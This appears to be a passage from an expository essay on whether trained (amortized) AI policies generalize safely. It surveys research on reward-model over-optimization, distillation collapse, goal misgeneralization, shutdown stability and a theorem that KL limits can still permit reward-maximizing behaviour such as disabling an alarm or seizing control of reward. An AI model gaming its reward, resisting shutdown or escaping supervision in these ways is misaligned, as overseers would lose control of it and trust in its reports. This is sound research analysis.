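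The size of the trained model's lead depended on the judge. In two checks across all prompts, people rated a single picture from the trained model 5.5 and 6.5 points above the best of 16 pictures from the original model, as chosen by a separate model. On the main automatic test, the gap was 9.3 points. That test included an object detector similar to the one that supplied the training reward, and the detector missed more of the original model's correct pictures than of the trained model's. A policy can look better than it is when its judge resembles its training objective.

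### Copying the search into a policy

Developers can also train a policy to imitate best-of-$n$. The simplest method, expert iteration, runs best-of-$n$ on many prompts and fine-tunes the policy on the winning answers. This is behavioral cloning of the search. It minimizes the KL divergence from the search's distribution to the policy's, which penalizes the policy for leaving out answers that the search would give and can spread its probability too widely. Minimizing the reverse divergence penalizes answers that the search would rarely give and can leave the policy with too little variety. BOND combines the two divergences. In a test on summaries with $n = 8$, the combination brought the policy close to the search by both measures, while fine-tuning on the winners alone earned lower rewards.

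According to the inheritance argument, an accurate copy overshoots as much as the search does. In the earlier example, a perfect copy of best-of-64 would produce the worthless text 6.2% of the time, as the original does, but would generate one sample instead of 64.

Copying also removes the limit that sampling compute places on $n$. Taking the best of $n$ answers from a policy that already imitates best-of-$n$ is equivalent to best-of-$n^2$ on the original model. Sessa and colleagues use this to train in rounds, each time imitating the best of two answers from a slowly updated copy of the policy. Ten perfect rounds would be equivalent to best-of-1,024 and would increase the worthless text from 0.1% of answers to 64%.

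Sessa and colleagues acknowledge that raising $n$ too far will eventually cause over-optimization. They conjecture that their method resists it better than ordinary reinforcement learning because its effective reward is the logarithm of an answer's rank. Moving from the bottom 1% of answers to the bottom 2% raises that reward by 0.69, while moving from the 98th percentile to the 99th raises it by only 0.01, so the policy learns mainly to avoid bad answers. This should help if the proxy is best at recognizing bad answers, but it can't help with a worthless answer that the proxy ranks first. Their reward curves, which rise from round to round, can't rule out over-optimization because they plot the reward model's own scores, which would rise in an over-optimized policy too.

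In AlpacaFarm, the quality of policies trained by expert iteration also rose and then fell as $n$ increased, so these policies overshot too. They also lost much of the benefit of the search. People preferred the original model's answers to those of a reference model 44.3% of the time. Best-of-1,024 raised this to 50.7%, but the policy trained on best-of-$n$ answers reached only 45.7%. With simulated judges, the trained policy kept more of the gain, rising from 36.7% to 41.9%, compared with 45.0% for the search. Dubois and colleagues conclude that the improvement from best-of-$n$ is not straightforward to acquire by training.

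### A good teacher as a flawed reward

So far the flaw has been in a reward model. Imitating a teacher can also introduce a flaw, even when there is no reward model and the teacher's answers are fine.

On-policy distillation is now a common way to train a small language model from a larger one. The student writes an answer, and at every token (a word or part of a word) the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given to each possible next token. As in DAgger, the student learns from situations that it reached itself. Training minimizes the KL divergence from the student's probabilities $\pi_S$ to the teacher's $\pi_T$. For any text $h$ written so far,

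$$-\text{KL}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_S}[\log \pi_T(a \mid h)] + \mathcal{H}(\pi_S),$$

where $a$ is the next token and $\mathcal{H}$, the entropy, measures how varied the student's choices are. The first term is the same as a reward equal to the logarithm of the teacher's probability. The student is thus optimizing against the teacher's predictions, and those may be poor guides when the student has written something that the teacher never would.

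In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (October 2026), Cui, Yan and colleagues showed how badly this can go. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student from a 4-billion-parameter teacher, both from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, on prompts from a dataset of reasoning problems, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. The table gives the results on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

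| Model | Correct | Average length in tokens | Answers cut off at the limit | Severely repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before training | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The student learned some mathematics, but nearly all of its answers ran on until they hit the length limit. The optimization itself had worked normally, and the loss fell smoothly. When Cui and colleagues sorted the untrained student's answers by how favorably the teacher's probabilities compared with the student's, those in the top tenth were almost never correct and were unusually long and repetitive. Training made such answers more common, much as best-of-$n$ does with overrated answers.

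This result is consistent with the inheritance argument, because the student did not closely copy the teacher. The teacher hit the length limit in 2.1% of its answers and the student in 99.4%, so the total variation distance between them was at least 0.97 on these problems. When the distance is that large, the teacher's good behavior provides almost no guarantee about the student's.

Other pairs of models did well. Other researchers had produced one teacher by reinforcement learning from the same starting model as the student. With this teacher, the student's accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%, and no answers were severely repetitive. The teacher's scores favored correct and shorter answers. Distillation made good answers more frequent, but Cui and colleagues found no problem that only the trained student could solve. With up to 1,024 attempts per problem and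 some checking by hand, the untrained student solved 73 problems, and the student trained by this teacher solved 65 of them.

To test their explanation, Cui and colleagues kept the bad teacher but left out of the training loss every answer that reached the length limit. The student recovered from the repetition, and its average accuracy on four sets of problems rose from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though only about a tenth of its answers still counted toward training. Starting from a student that had already learned from worked examples prevented the collapse and gave an average accuracy of 16.4%. The experiments cover only small models and mathematics, but larger Qwen3 teachers, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, produced a similar failure.

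### Repetition that lowers the measured distance

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had identified one cause in August, in *Mismatch Matters*. When text has repeated itself several times, a language model predicts that the repetition will continue. So once the student falls into a loop, the teacher predicts the same continuation as the student, and the measured difference between them almost vanishes.

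In experiments by Yu and colleagues, the share of student answers with repetitive loops rose from 16.8% before training to 48.4% afterwards. One student wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times. To isolate the effect of repetition, they took loops from student answers, varied the number of repetitions and measured the divergence on the same text that followed. Sixteen repetitions reduced the divergence by a factor of 63. When the teacher continued from inside a student's loop, it kept the loop going in 93% of cases.

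A developer who monitors the average divergence per token could easily miss this. Suppose a student's answer starts with 200 tokens of poor reasoning, at 0.5 nats each, and continues with a loop of 7,800 tokens at 0.0004 nats each. The average is about 0.013 nats per token, which looks like excellent agreement, but the total is about 103 nats, nearly all of it from the opening. A low average per token therefore doesn't establish the closeness over whole courses of action that the inheritance argument requires.

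Agreement between student and teacher is also a poor guide to where the student can learn. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, standard distillation gave the student an accuracy of 6.9%. Training only on the 60% of positions where the two models agreed most gave 7.2%, and training only on the 20% where they agreed least gave 14.6%. Their full method limits the penalty for tokens to which the teacher assigns very low probability, and directly trains the student on tokens that are likely under the teacher but that the student rarely produces. It reached about 20% accuracy and cut the average answer from 22,395 tokens to 7,294.

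Training a student to copy a teacher is also optimization. Its objective is closeness to the teacher, and training can exploit flaws in how closeness is measured, just as it can exploit flaws in a reward model. If the student is trained on the teacher's own answers, the teacher doesn't have to score unusual text, but the student is left unprepared for its own mistakes. On-policy distillation prepares the student for those mistakes but relies on the teacher's predictions where they may be least reliable. With either method, the student can behave badly in situations where the teacher would not, so developers have to test the student's complete answers as well as the teacher's.

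## Conservative generalization in unfamiliar situations

Developers can test a student only in the situations they think of. In other situations, they have to rely on how its network generalizes. The main hope is that amortized policies generalize conservatively, so that in an unfamiliar situation a policy does something close to what it has done before. Millidge makes this case in the post that introduced the terms "direct optimization" and "amortized optimization".

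### The case for conservatism

A planner with enough computing power can produce behavior that, in Millidge's words, "diverges arbitrarily from its previous behaviour". An amortized policy relies on its network alone, and he thinks current networks almost certainly can't generalize accurately to situations arbitrarily far from their training data. This limitation may be an advantage for safety, though engineers normally regard it as a defect. When the delivery robot's usual door is locked, a search finds the fire exit. A network trained on three years of trips through an open door has no training examples that connect locked doors with fire exits, so it will probably push at the door or stop. Both failures are easy to foresee and leave safeguards intact.

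The argument is stronger for complicated plans, because very few of the ways a network can go wrong in a new situation amount to a competent scheme. Suppose escaping supervision takes 20 particular actions in a row, with ten options at each step. A policy whose errors are unrelated to that plan would complete it by chance about once in $10^{20}$ attempts.

Millidge doesn't expect better networks to change this, because a better amortized optimizer only models its data more exactly. His example is asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to align AI. The training data contain no such textbook, only people speculating about what one might look like, so a better model would produce more convincing speculation. The model could still hit on a correct solution by misgeneralizing, but Millidge thinks this should become less likely as models improve.

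By the same reasoning, if unsafe outcomes have low probability in the data, extra computing power should make the policy safer, and the main remaining danger is that the network wrongly assigns probability to dangerous behavior. Millidge thinks developers can forecast even this error. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate a network's error to its size, data and computing power, and they usually show steeply diminishing returns. If the error is proportional to $C^{-0.1}$, where $C$ is the computing power, ten times as much computing power reduces it by 21%, and halving it takes about a thousand times as much. Sudden jumps in ability would then be unlikely. Millidge concludes that, at least in theory, developers can characterize a policy's behavior outside its training distribution before they deploy it.

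### What a scaling law measures

One commenter on the post doubted the last step because researchers measure scaling laws on data from the training distribution. The commenter was not sure that such laws "can tell us anything about out-of-distribution scaling laws". Larger models trained on more data will probably misgeneralize less, but it is hard to say how much less because nobody can list all the unfamiliar situations.

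The straight line fitted to $x^2$ between 0 and 1 shows that error on the training distribution may have little to do with error outside it. Anyone can calculate the line's average error on the training distribution in advance, but its error at $x = 3$ is 6.17, and adding more cases between 0 and 1 will not reduce it.

Low training error also does not keep a model near its past behavior. The line and the quadratic disagreed at $x = 3$, and other models can disagree far more. A look-up table that copies the nearest solved case returns 1 there, while the function $x^2 + 0.001x^{20}$, which is never off by more than 0.001 on the training distribution, returns about 3.5 million. Only the look-up table repeats an earlier output. Whether a model extrapolates conservatively depends on its class of functions and on which member of that class training selects.

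Another commenter objected more generally that Millidge may be mistaking a feature of today's networks for a property of amortization itself. Any rule that maps situations to actions could be learned from data, including the rule a planner follows. If someone had a dataset of exactly what a superintelligent system should do to solve alignment, a network could clone that behavior. So a system is not benign just because it is amortized.

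A reply in the same thread cited the textbook example as evidence that Millidge's distinction does rule something out. It does, but what it rules out depends on the data and the network. A model limited to its data's posterior can't reliably produce solutions far better than any the data support. This limits the model's skill, but doesn't guarantee that whatever it does instead will be harmless.

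### The coin and the end of the level

The best-known evidence on how trained policies fail in unfamiliar situations comes from the game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in levels where it started on the left and had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin by the right-hand wall. The coin was worth 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ended the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places within reach, the agent ran past it and still competently reached the end of the level.

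This is goal misgeneralization, in which a policy keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal. As Millidge would expect, the agent stayed close to its past behavior. But the calculation with 20 actions assumed that a policy's errors are unrelated to any plan, whereas the CoinRun agent skillfully carried out a long sequence of actions that no longer served the intended goal. A policy that has learned a harmful skill could also use it in new situations.

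More varied training reduces the problem. Langosco and colleagues trained several agents, placing the coin randomly in a different share of levels for each, and the failure became rarer as that share grew. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that modest variety can be enough. An agent trained with coins spread evenly over only the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere in the level.

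*CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that an agent called ACE learned to go for the coin even though its rewarded training used only ordinary levels, with the coin at the end. After that training, ACE continued to learn on levels with the coin elsewhere, where it received no information about rewards. It therefore still needed experience of the changed levels, though not information about their rewards.

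These are small agents in one simple game, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. The ambiguity is more general, though. When two goals both fit a policy's training, which one it follows afterwards depends on the network's own tendencies. Developers can vary the coin's position only if they have noticed that the coin and the wall always appear together.

### An ideal imitator with an optimizer on top

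In Millidge's account, the ideal amortized optimizer reproduces the exact posterior given its data. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem about such an ideal imitator in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, and the result is less reassuring than Millidge's account suggests.

The theorem concerns language models that developers train first on human text and then by reward. In the second stage, a penalty on KL divergence keeps the new policy close to the policy from the first stage, called the base policy. Developers intend this penalty to keep the new policy from doing anything that people would not do, but it measures distance from the base policy, which imitates people imperfectly.

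Suppose the people never disable a certain alarm, and the imitator gives that action a probability of 1%. The imitator still predicts the people very well, with a KL divergence of only 0.01 nats. A new policy that always disables the alarm has a divergence of $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the people. A penalty that allows 5 nats of divergence from the imitator therefore permits this policy.

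Enough data can drive the 1% down to zero in familiar situations, but Cohen and colleagues show why an ideal imitator has to remain uncertain in new ones. Their imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how the people choose their actions. Each hypothesis is a computer program, and a program of length $\ell$ bits starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, which favors simple explanations. The imitator updates these weights as it observes more of the people's actions.

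Any program that predicts the people well can be altered so that, once event $E$ has happened, it chooses whatever actions bring nearly the highest possible reward. Until $E$ happens, the original and altered programs make exactly the same predictions, so the data can't change their relative weights. If the alteration adds $\Delta$ bits, the altered programs together keep at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight. When $E$ does happen, the imitator gives at least that much probability to the reward-maximizing behavior. An agent that adopts this behavior therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about $\Delta$ bits, or $0.69\Delta$ nats.

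The number of extra bits is

$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi) + d,$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes something. $U$ is the agent's objective, which can be as simple as adding up rewards. The third term involves the target value $v$ that the agent's policy has to exceed and the probability $\xi$ that the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant $d$ covers the code for a search through possible actions. The added clause is in effect a small planner, and this is why the behavior is cheap to describe however elaborate the resulting actions are.

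The bound covers the agent's whole lifetime, but nearly all of the penalty comes at the beginning. Once the agent has started on the new behavior, the altered programs predict its actions better than the originals do, so their weight grows and the imitator assigns more probability to that behavior continuing.

How much this matters depends on the KL budget. If the clause took 1,000 bits (an invented figure), switching would use up to 693 nats, and a total budget of 20 nats would rule out a switch that used the full 693. But a budget of 0.01 nats per token, which looks strict, allows 10,000 nats over a million tokens. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider total KL divergence instead of the amount per token.

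More training data barely helps. The amount of data does not appear in $\Delta$. It matters only because the simplest events will already have happened, so $E$ must be more complicated. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

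Millidge's claim holds for a policy that only imitates. Sampling actions from the ideal imitator would produce the maximizing behavior with a probability of perhaps $2^{-1000}$, which in practice means never. But an optimizer that searches for unlikely behavior can still find it, and reinforcement learning can amplify behavior that ordinary sampling would not produce. A policy that is safe as an imitator may therefore be unsafe as a starting point for further optimization.

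The theorem proves that a dangerous policy exists within the budget, but not that training would find it. It applies to danger only if near-maximal reward requires bad behavior, as it would if an agent could secure its reward permanently only by taking control of that reward from people. The ideal imitator is uncomputable, so nobody can run it, but Cohen and colleagues cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalize well because they approximate the imitator's preference for short programs.

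Switching to a different measure of distance does not solve the problem. The inheritance bound uses total variation distance. Under a limit on that distance, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even if the base policy copies the people perfectly. An agent with a limit just above 0.1 could do the worst possible thing in 10% of runs, even though the people never do it. A limit on KL divergence at least prevents the agent from taking actions that have zero probability under the base policy.

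Readers of the forum LessWrong discussed whether the weakness is specific to imitation. One argued that if an agent can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation, an imitator can probably extrapolate normal behavior to the same situation. Another replied that reward extends further than behavior, since a person might reward an AI system for curing malaria even if they would not have taken the same steps themselves. The second view fits the theorem better, because a program for "maximize this reward" applies in every situation, while a record of normal behavior covers only some. But developers will be tempted to loosen the constraint, because some of those unfamiliar steps would be valuable.

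### A teacher that stays silent

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a language model. They used Mixtral, an open model trained only to predict text, both as the base policy and to play a student in a conversation. The agent being trained played the teacher and was rewarded for the positivity of the student's replies, which a second model scored from 0 to 1. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. Instead of penalizing the agent's KL divergence from Mixtral, they capped it at either 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

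The agents learned to leave the teacher's turns empty, because the student then tends to reply with nothing as well, and an empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used most of it on the first few turns, after which Mixtral itself predicted that the silence would continue. The agent also used some of the budget to switch once from double to single spacing, which left room for more turns and more rewards. A budget of 10 nats was too small to make the silence reliable, but the agent used almost all of it trying.

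People do not stay silent in this setting, but in the transcripts the teacher fails to respond to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". Under a limit of 10 nats, a policy can make a kind of conversation certain only if the base model gives it a probability of at least 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations looks like this. The base model apparently gave the pattern too high a probability because it is simple.

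In longer conversations with the same total divergence budget, the share of empty turns stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, although the divergence per token fell. GPT-3.5, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts and rated the base model's above the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of cases and above the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%.

The experiment supports the part of the theory about simple behavior. It doesn't test the claim that reward maximization itself is simple enough for an imitator to expect it, because silence would be a simple pattern under any reward. Neither Mixtral nor the training process was strong enough to test that claim. The reward was also deliberately crude, so the silence is evidence about how much a KL limit permits, but not about how often ordinary training goes wrong.

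### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". Their alternative imitator keeps a set of hypotheses that are still plausible and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them gives it. Suppose there are three plausible hypotheses about what people would do near the alarm:

| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Cautious imitator |
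|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable it | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Wait | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Leave | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The last column adds up to 0.80, and with the remaining probability of 0.20 the imitator asks a person what to do. If one of the plausible hypotheses describes the people correctly, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do. Any policy within a given KL budget of this imitator is then within the same budget of the people, and it never takes an action that they would never take.

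The drawback is that the system sometimes stops and asks. An earlier theorem by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda shows that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over infinite time, so requests must eventually become rare. A greater obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute the cautious imitator efficiently. An ensemble of several networks might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible, because all its members could miss the same hypothesis.

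### Students of safe and unsafe controllers

If policies stay close to what they have learned, a student of a careful teacher should remain careful on new tasks. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) tested this by training some students on a safe teacher and others on a teacher that did the same tasks while ignoring safety. They then compared how closely each student matched its teacher on tasks it had not trained on.

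The experiments used three settings. In the first, a controller steers a simple mathematical system, and the safe teacher also prepares for the worst possible disturbances. In the second, a small network flies a simulated quadcopter to a target. One safe teacher avoids forbidden regions, and another withstands adversarial pushes. In the third, a language model with a billion parameters does office tasks in customer-management software. Its teacher is GPT-5.2, with or without safety instructions, such as to notify the user before saving personal information.

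| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical system | Safe | 2.16 | 4,018 |
| | Unsafe | 1.36 | 33.8 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoids regions | 0.61 | 145 |
| | Safe, withstands pushes | 0.71 | 194 |
| | Unsafe | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Office tasks | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The errors are distances between the student's output and the teacher's, measured on a different scale in each setting. On training tasks, the students of safe and unsafe teachers did about equally well. On new tasks, the safe teacher's student always had the larger error, by more than 100 times in the mathematical system and about 1.5 times in the office software. A shortage of data did not cause this gap, because in a version of the mathematical system where both students matched their teachers perfectly on every training task, the errors on new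 tasks were still 1,266 for the safe teacher's student and 14 for the unsafe teacher's.

Slutzky and colleagues explain this with the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in input that caused it. A function with a large constant can change abruptly between two training examples, and so is harder to learn from examples. Their function takes a description of the task and gives the best controller for it. Under certain conditions, they prove that the constant for safe controllers is at least

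$$\frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\| \, (2 + 4\|B\|^2 \|R^{-1}\|)}$$

times the constant for unsafe ones. Here $\|A\|$ measures how much of the system's state carries over from one step to the next, $\|B\|$ how strongly the controls act, and $\|R^{-1}\|$ how cheap they are to use. The factor $\alpha$ is at most 1 and depends on how these properties line up. If $\alpha$, $\|B\|$ and $\|R^{-1}\|$ are all 1, the expression is $1/(6\|A\|)$. That is 3.3 when $\|A\|$ is 0.05, but only 0.83 when it is 0.2, in which case the theorem does not show that safe control is harder to learn. In simulations, the estimated constant was consistently higher for safe controllers, even when the theorem's conditions did not hold.

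In the quadcopter example, moving the target by a centimeter barely changes the best route when there are no forbidden regions, but it can switch the best route from the left side to the right when a forbidden region is in the way. A student trained on a few targets can predict the direct route to a new one fairly well, but it may not correctly predict which way to go around a forbidden region.

This result looks like the opposite of the one for Leela's network, which leaned toward safe moves in chess, but both may occur because networks generalize toward simple rules and lose the exceptions. In chess, the simple rule is to keep one's pieces, and a winning sacrifice is an exception. The quadcopter's simple rule is to fly toward the target, and safety requires exceptions to it. If so, whether a copy becomes more or less safe in an unfamiliar situation depends on whether the safe behavior is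 the simpler one, and "conservative" is a misleading name for the tendency.

The comparison matters for the inheritance argument because it suggests that a student may keep a careless planner's behavior on new tasks more faithfully than a careful planner's. The evidence is limited because the errors measure disagreement with the teacher, not accidents. They include harmless differences, such as a student steering slightly further from a forbidden region than its teacher does. Slutzky and colleagues also studied only imitation, so their results leave open whether safety learned through trial and error would transfer better.

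### Stability under small changes

Guarantees are easier to obtain when the new situation differs only slightly from the old one. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, ask whether an agent that accepts shutdown in one environment will also accept it in a similar one. They prove that it will in two kinds of cases, but also describe natural cases where an arbitrarily small change produces an agent that never shuts down.

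The first positive result, from Gunter and colleagues, is that small enough changes to the environment do not make an agent with a close-to-optimal policy take longer to shut down. They measure the size of a change by how much the rewards differ and how differently actions turn out. The margin between the agent's options matters. Suppose shutting down is worth 1 to an agent and carrying on is worth 0.9. If a new environment changes each value by less than 0.05, shutting down is still the better choice. But if both options are worth exactly 1 and the agent shuts down only because of how it breaks ties, adding a millionth to the value of carrying on reverses its decision. Tests in the original environment would show the same behavior in both cases.

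Their other positive result doesn't require the policy to be nearly optimal, and its conditions fit some models of language models. It limits how fast the probability of shutting down can fall as the environment changes. Suppose an agent shuts down with probability 0.99 in testing, and this probability can fall by at most 0.5 per unit of distance from the test environment. At a distance of 0.1, the agent still shuts down with probability at least 0.94. At a distance of 2, the lower bound is below zero, so it guarantees nothing.

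Results of this kind define conservative generalization precisely and show that it holds near the tested environments. They apply to planners with a large enough margin as well as to networks, so amortized policies are not the only agents that stay close to past behavior under small changes. To use such a bound, developers would need to know how sensitive the agent is and how far its new environment is from the one they tested.

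## Pursuit of new goals

The case for amortized policies is that they generalize conservatively and can't take up a goal they were not trained on. A planner can search for actions that serve any objective someone writes down. In Millidge's account, the optimizing happens during training, and in a new situation the trained policy generalizes from what it learned to do then, without optimizing for reward.

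Whether he is right depends on what counts as a new goal. A person may supply the goal as an input, such as the coordinates of a shelf that a robot has never visited. The evidence would then be success on goals outside the trained range, with the network's weights fixed. The policy may instead have to infer the goal from feedback while it acts. In that case, the evidence would be a score that rises from one attempt to the next on an unfamiliar task, again with fixed weights. A policy might also form a goal that nobody supplied or rewarded. This is the hardest to establish, because one odd action proves little. The policy would have to pursue the same outcome in many situations, find other means when the usual ones fail, and give up some of what its training rewarded.

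### Goals supplied as an input

A goal-conditioned policy, written $\pi(u \mid x, g)$, chooses an action $u$ from the situation $x$ and a goal $g$. In Amos's terms, the goal is part of the context. Training data are easy to collect, because a recording of a robot driving from one place to another shows how to reach every place along the way. Developers can label an early step of the recording with any later position as its goal and train the network to reproduce the action taken at that step. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) says that a policy of this kind should handle unseen goals better than one that imitates an expert pursuing a single reward.

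Some new goals only require the policy to recombine familiar behaviors, which researchers call stitching. Suppose some recordings show a robot driving from the loading dock to the lobby, and others from the lobby to the laboratory. To get from the dock to the laboratory, the robot must combine the two trips. This is difficult because, as *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) explains, ordinary training pairs each situation only with goals that the same demonstrator could go on to reach, so no example joins the two trips.

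Goals outside the range of the recorded demonstrations are harder to reach. *Bilinear Flow Policy* (Jung, Sangeetha et al., 2026) tested such goals on simulated robots in object-handling tasks. A standard goal-conditioned policy succeeded in 30% of trials, while a policy with a special structure succeeded in 79%, compared with 97% when the goals lay within the demonstrated range. On a real robot that had to place a mug and insert a pipette, the standard policy reached 18% of the new goals and the specially structured policy reached 50%.

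The special policy first retrieves a recorded example and computes how the new case differs from it, then predicts actions from the example and the difference together. Suppose the recordings cover shelf positions from 0 to 10 and the new shelf is at 14. The policy can treat this as the example at 8 plus a shift of 6. The recordings already include shifts of 6, for instance between positions 2 and 8, so both parts of the new goal are familiar. The method can extend no further than position 20, because no two recorded positions are more than 10 apart. It also relies on an assumption, which Jung and colleagues built into the network, that the example and the shift combine in a simple way to determine the right action.

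A more powerful network did not make the standard policy better at reaching new goals. When Jung and colleagues replaced a simple network with a transformer, the architecture behind language models, the standard policy's success on new goals fell from 30% to 20%, while the special policy's rose from 59% to 69%. All four versions succeeded at least 94% of the time on familiar goals. For the standard policy, lower error on familiar data also did not reliably mean lower error on new goals. This counts against Millidge's hope that developers can use scaling laws to forecast behavior outside the training distribution.

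Taken literally, the claim that an amortized policy can't pursue a new goal is false. But the new goals in these experiments are new values of an input that the designers had already chosen. If a policy accepts only positions as goals, for example, nobody can instruct it to save water. Whoever controls the input can still redirect the finished policy among the goals that its input can express, without further training.

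### The model of the world in a general policy

A policy that can achieve many different goals has to reflect how its surroundings work. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a precise version of this. Their environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, which can get from any state to any other. An action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent need not be perfect, but its chance of achieving each goal must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can query the policy can then estimate every transition probability with an error of at most

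$$\sqrt{\frac{2 P_{ss'}(a)\,(1 - P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.11 when $n$ is 51 and at most 0.03 when $n$ is 501. Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible reveals the probability to within about 0.03 if it performs at that level on sequences of 5,001 subgoals.

The proof works by offering the agent a choice. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with an unknown probability. The agent can step left to bet that the door will open at most $r$ times in the next 10 presses, or step right to bet that it will open more than $r$ times. If the true probability is 0.7, a perfect agent steps right for every $r$ up to 6 and left from 7 onwards. This switching point shows that the probability lies between about 0.65 and 0.74, and using more presses narrows the range.

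Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of this procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize and to environments they can't fully observe. For the theorem to apply to an agent that randomizes, the agent must do more than half as well as possible. Cifuentes also shows that the theorem holds for agents that are competent at a much smaller set of goals.

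If the agent pursues only outcomes that follow immediately from its first action, it just has to know which action is most likely to work, so its policy need not reveal anything about the probabilities. A competent agent can also be ignorant of rare events, which is serious if the event is an explosion. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the error bound with $n = 51$ and $\delta = 0.1$ is about 0.007, so the recovered model might leave the event out or make it several times too likely.

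The theorem does not imply that the agent wants anything. Every goal in the proof comes from the person asking the questions, who recovers a list of probabilities with no preferences among outcomes. Richens and colleagues also stress that their proof shows that the policy encodes a model, not that it uses the model to plan. A gigantic look-up table with the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem, since an outsider could work out the probabilities from its entries. Because the theorem assumes competence, it does not apply to goals at which a policy fails.

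Richens and colleagues' result undermines the idea that a trained policy lacks the knowledge a planner would need. An accurate model of the environment can serve any well-defined objective, so someone could extract it from the policy and use it to search for ways to achieve a goal the policy was never given. Richens and colleagues emphasize a more welcome use, helping people predict and check what a capable agent will do.

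### Goals inferred from feedback

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, asked whether a network could copy the process of learning instead of its result. They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and saved each complete learning history, from the first clumsy attempts to the final skilled ones. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from everything that came before it, by minimizing

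$$-\sum_t \log P_\theta(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, o_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the action, $o_t$ the current observation and $h_{t-1}$ the history of earlier observations, actions and rewards. This is behavioral cloning with the usual logarithmic loss. But the actions in the data get better over time, so to predict them well the network has to work out from past rewards what a slightly improved policy would do next. Laskin and colleagues describe the result as amortizing the learning algorithm itself.

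In one test, an agent had to find an invisible key in a room of 81 squares and then an invisible door. The training data covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible combinations of positions. With its weights fixed, a network trained to copy a learner improved over repeated attempts until it was nearly optimal on mostly unseen combinations. It needed a memory of two to four attempts to learn this well. A network trained in the same way on experts' finished behavior failed to explore or improve in most of the environments. When both networks received a record of mediocre play in a simpler version of the room, the one that copied experts stayed at roughly that level, while the one that copied a learner improved until it was close to optimal.

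Another test gave the agent 100 tries at ten slot machines. During training the rewards favored odd-numbered machines 95% of the time, but in the test they favored even-numbered machines just as often. The distilled network did nearly as well as the algorithm it had copied, whereas a policy that stayed close to its past choices would have kept playing the odd-numbered machines.

This is good evidence that an amortized policy can adapt to a goal it has to discover. A defender of Millidge's view could answer that the goal was never really new, because in every task the network received a number labeled as reward and acted as a learner would to get more of it. Only the location of the reward had changed. That is a fair description, but it makes the original claim much less reassuring. The network does stay close to its training, but in training it learned to find out what produces reward and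 then do it. If something harmful produced the reward, the same procedure could pursue that too. The experiments are small, though, and the new tasks closely resemble the old ones, so they don't show that a network could learn this way about an arbitrary goal in the outside world.

Laskin and colleagues also found that the network learned new tasks from less experience than the original algorithm needed, partly because the original algorithm ran many agents in parallel and the network copied their histories one at a time. The original algorithm eventually did slightly better, however.

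### Learning within a cost budget

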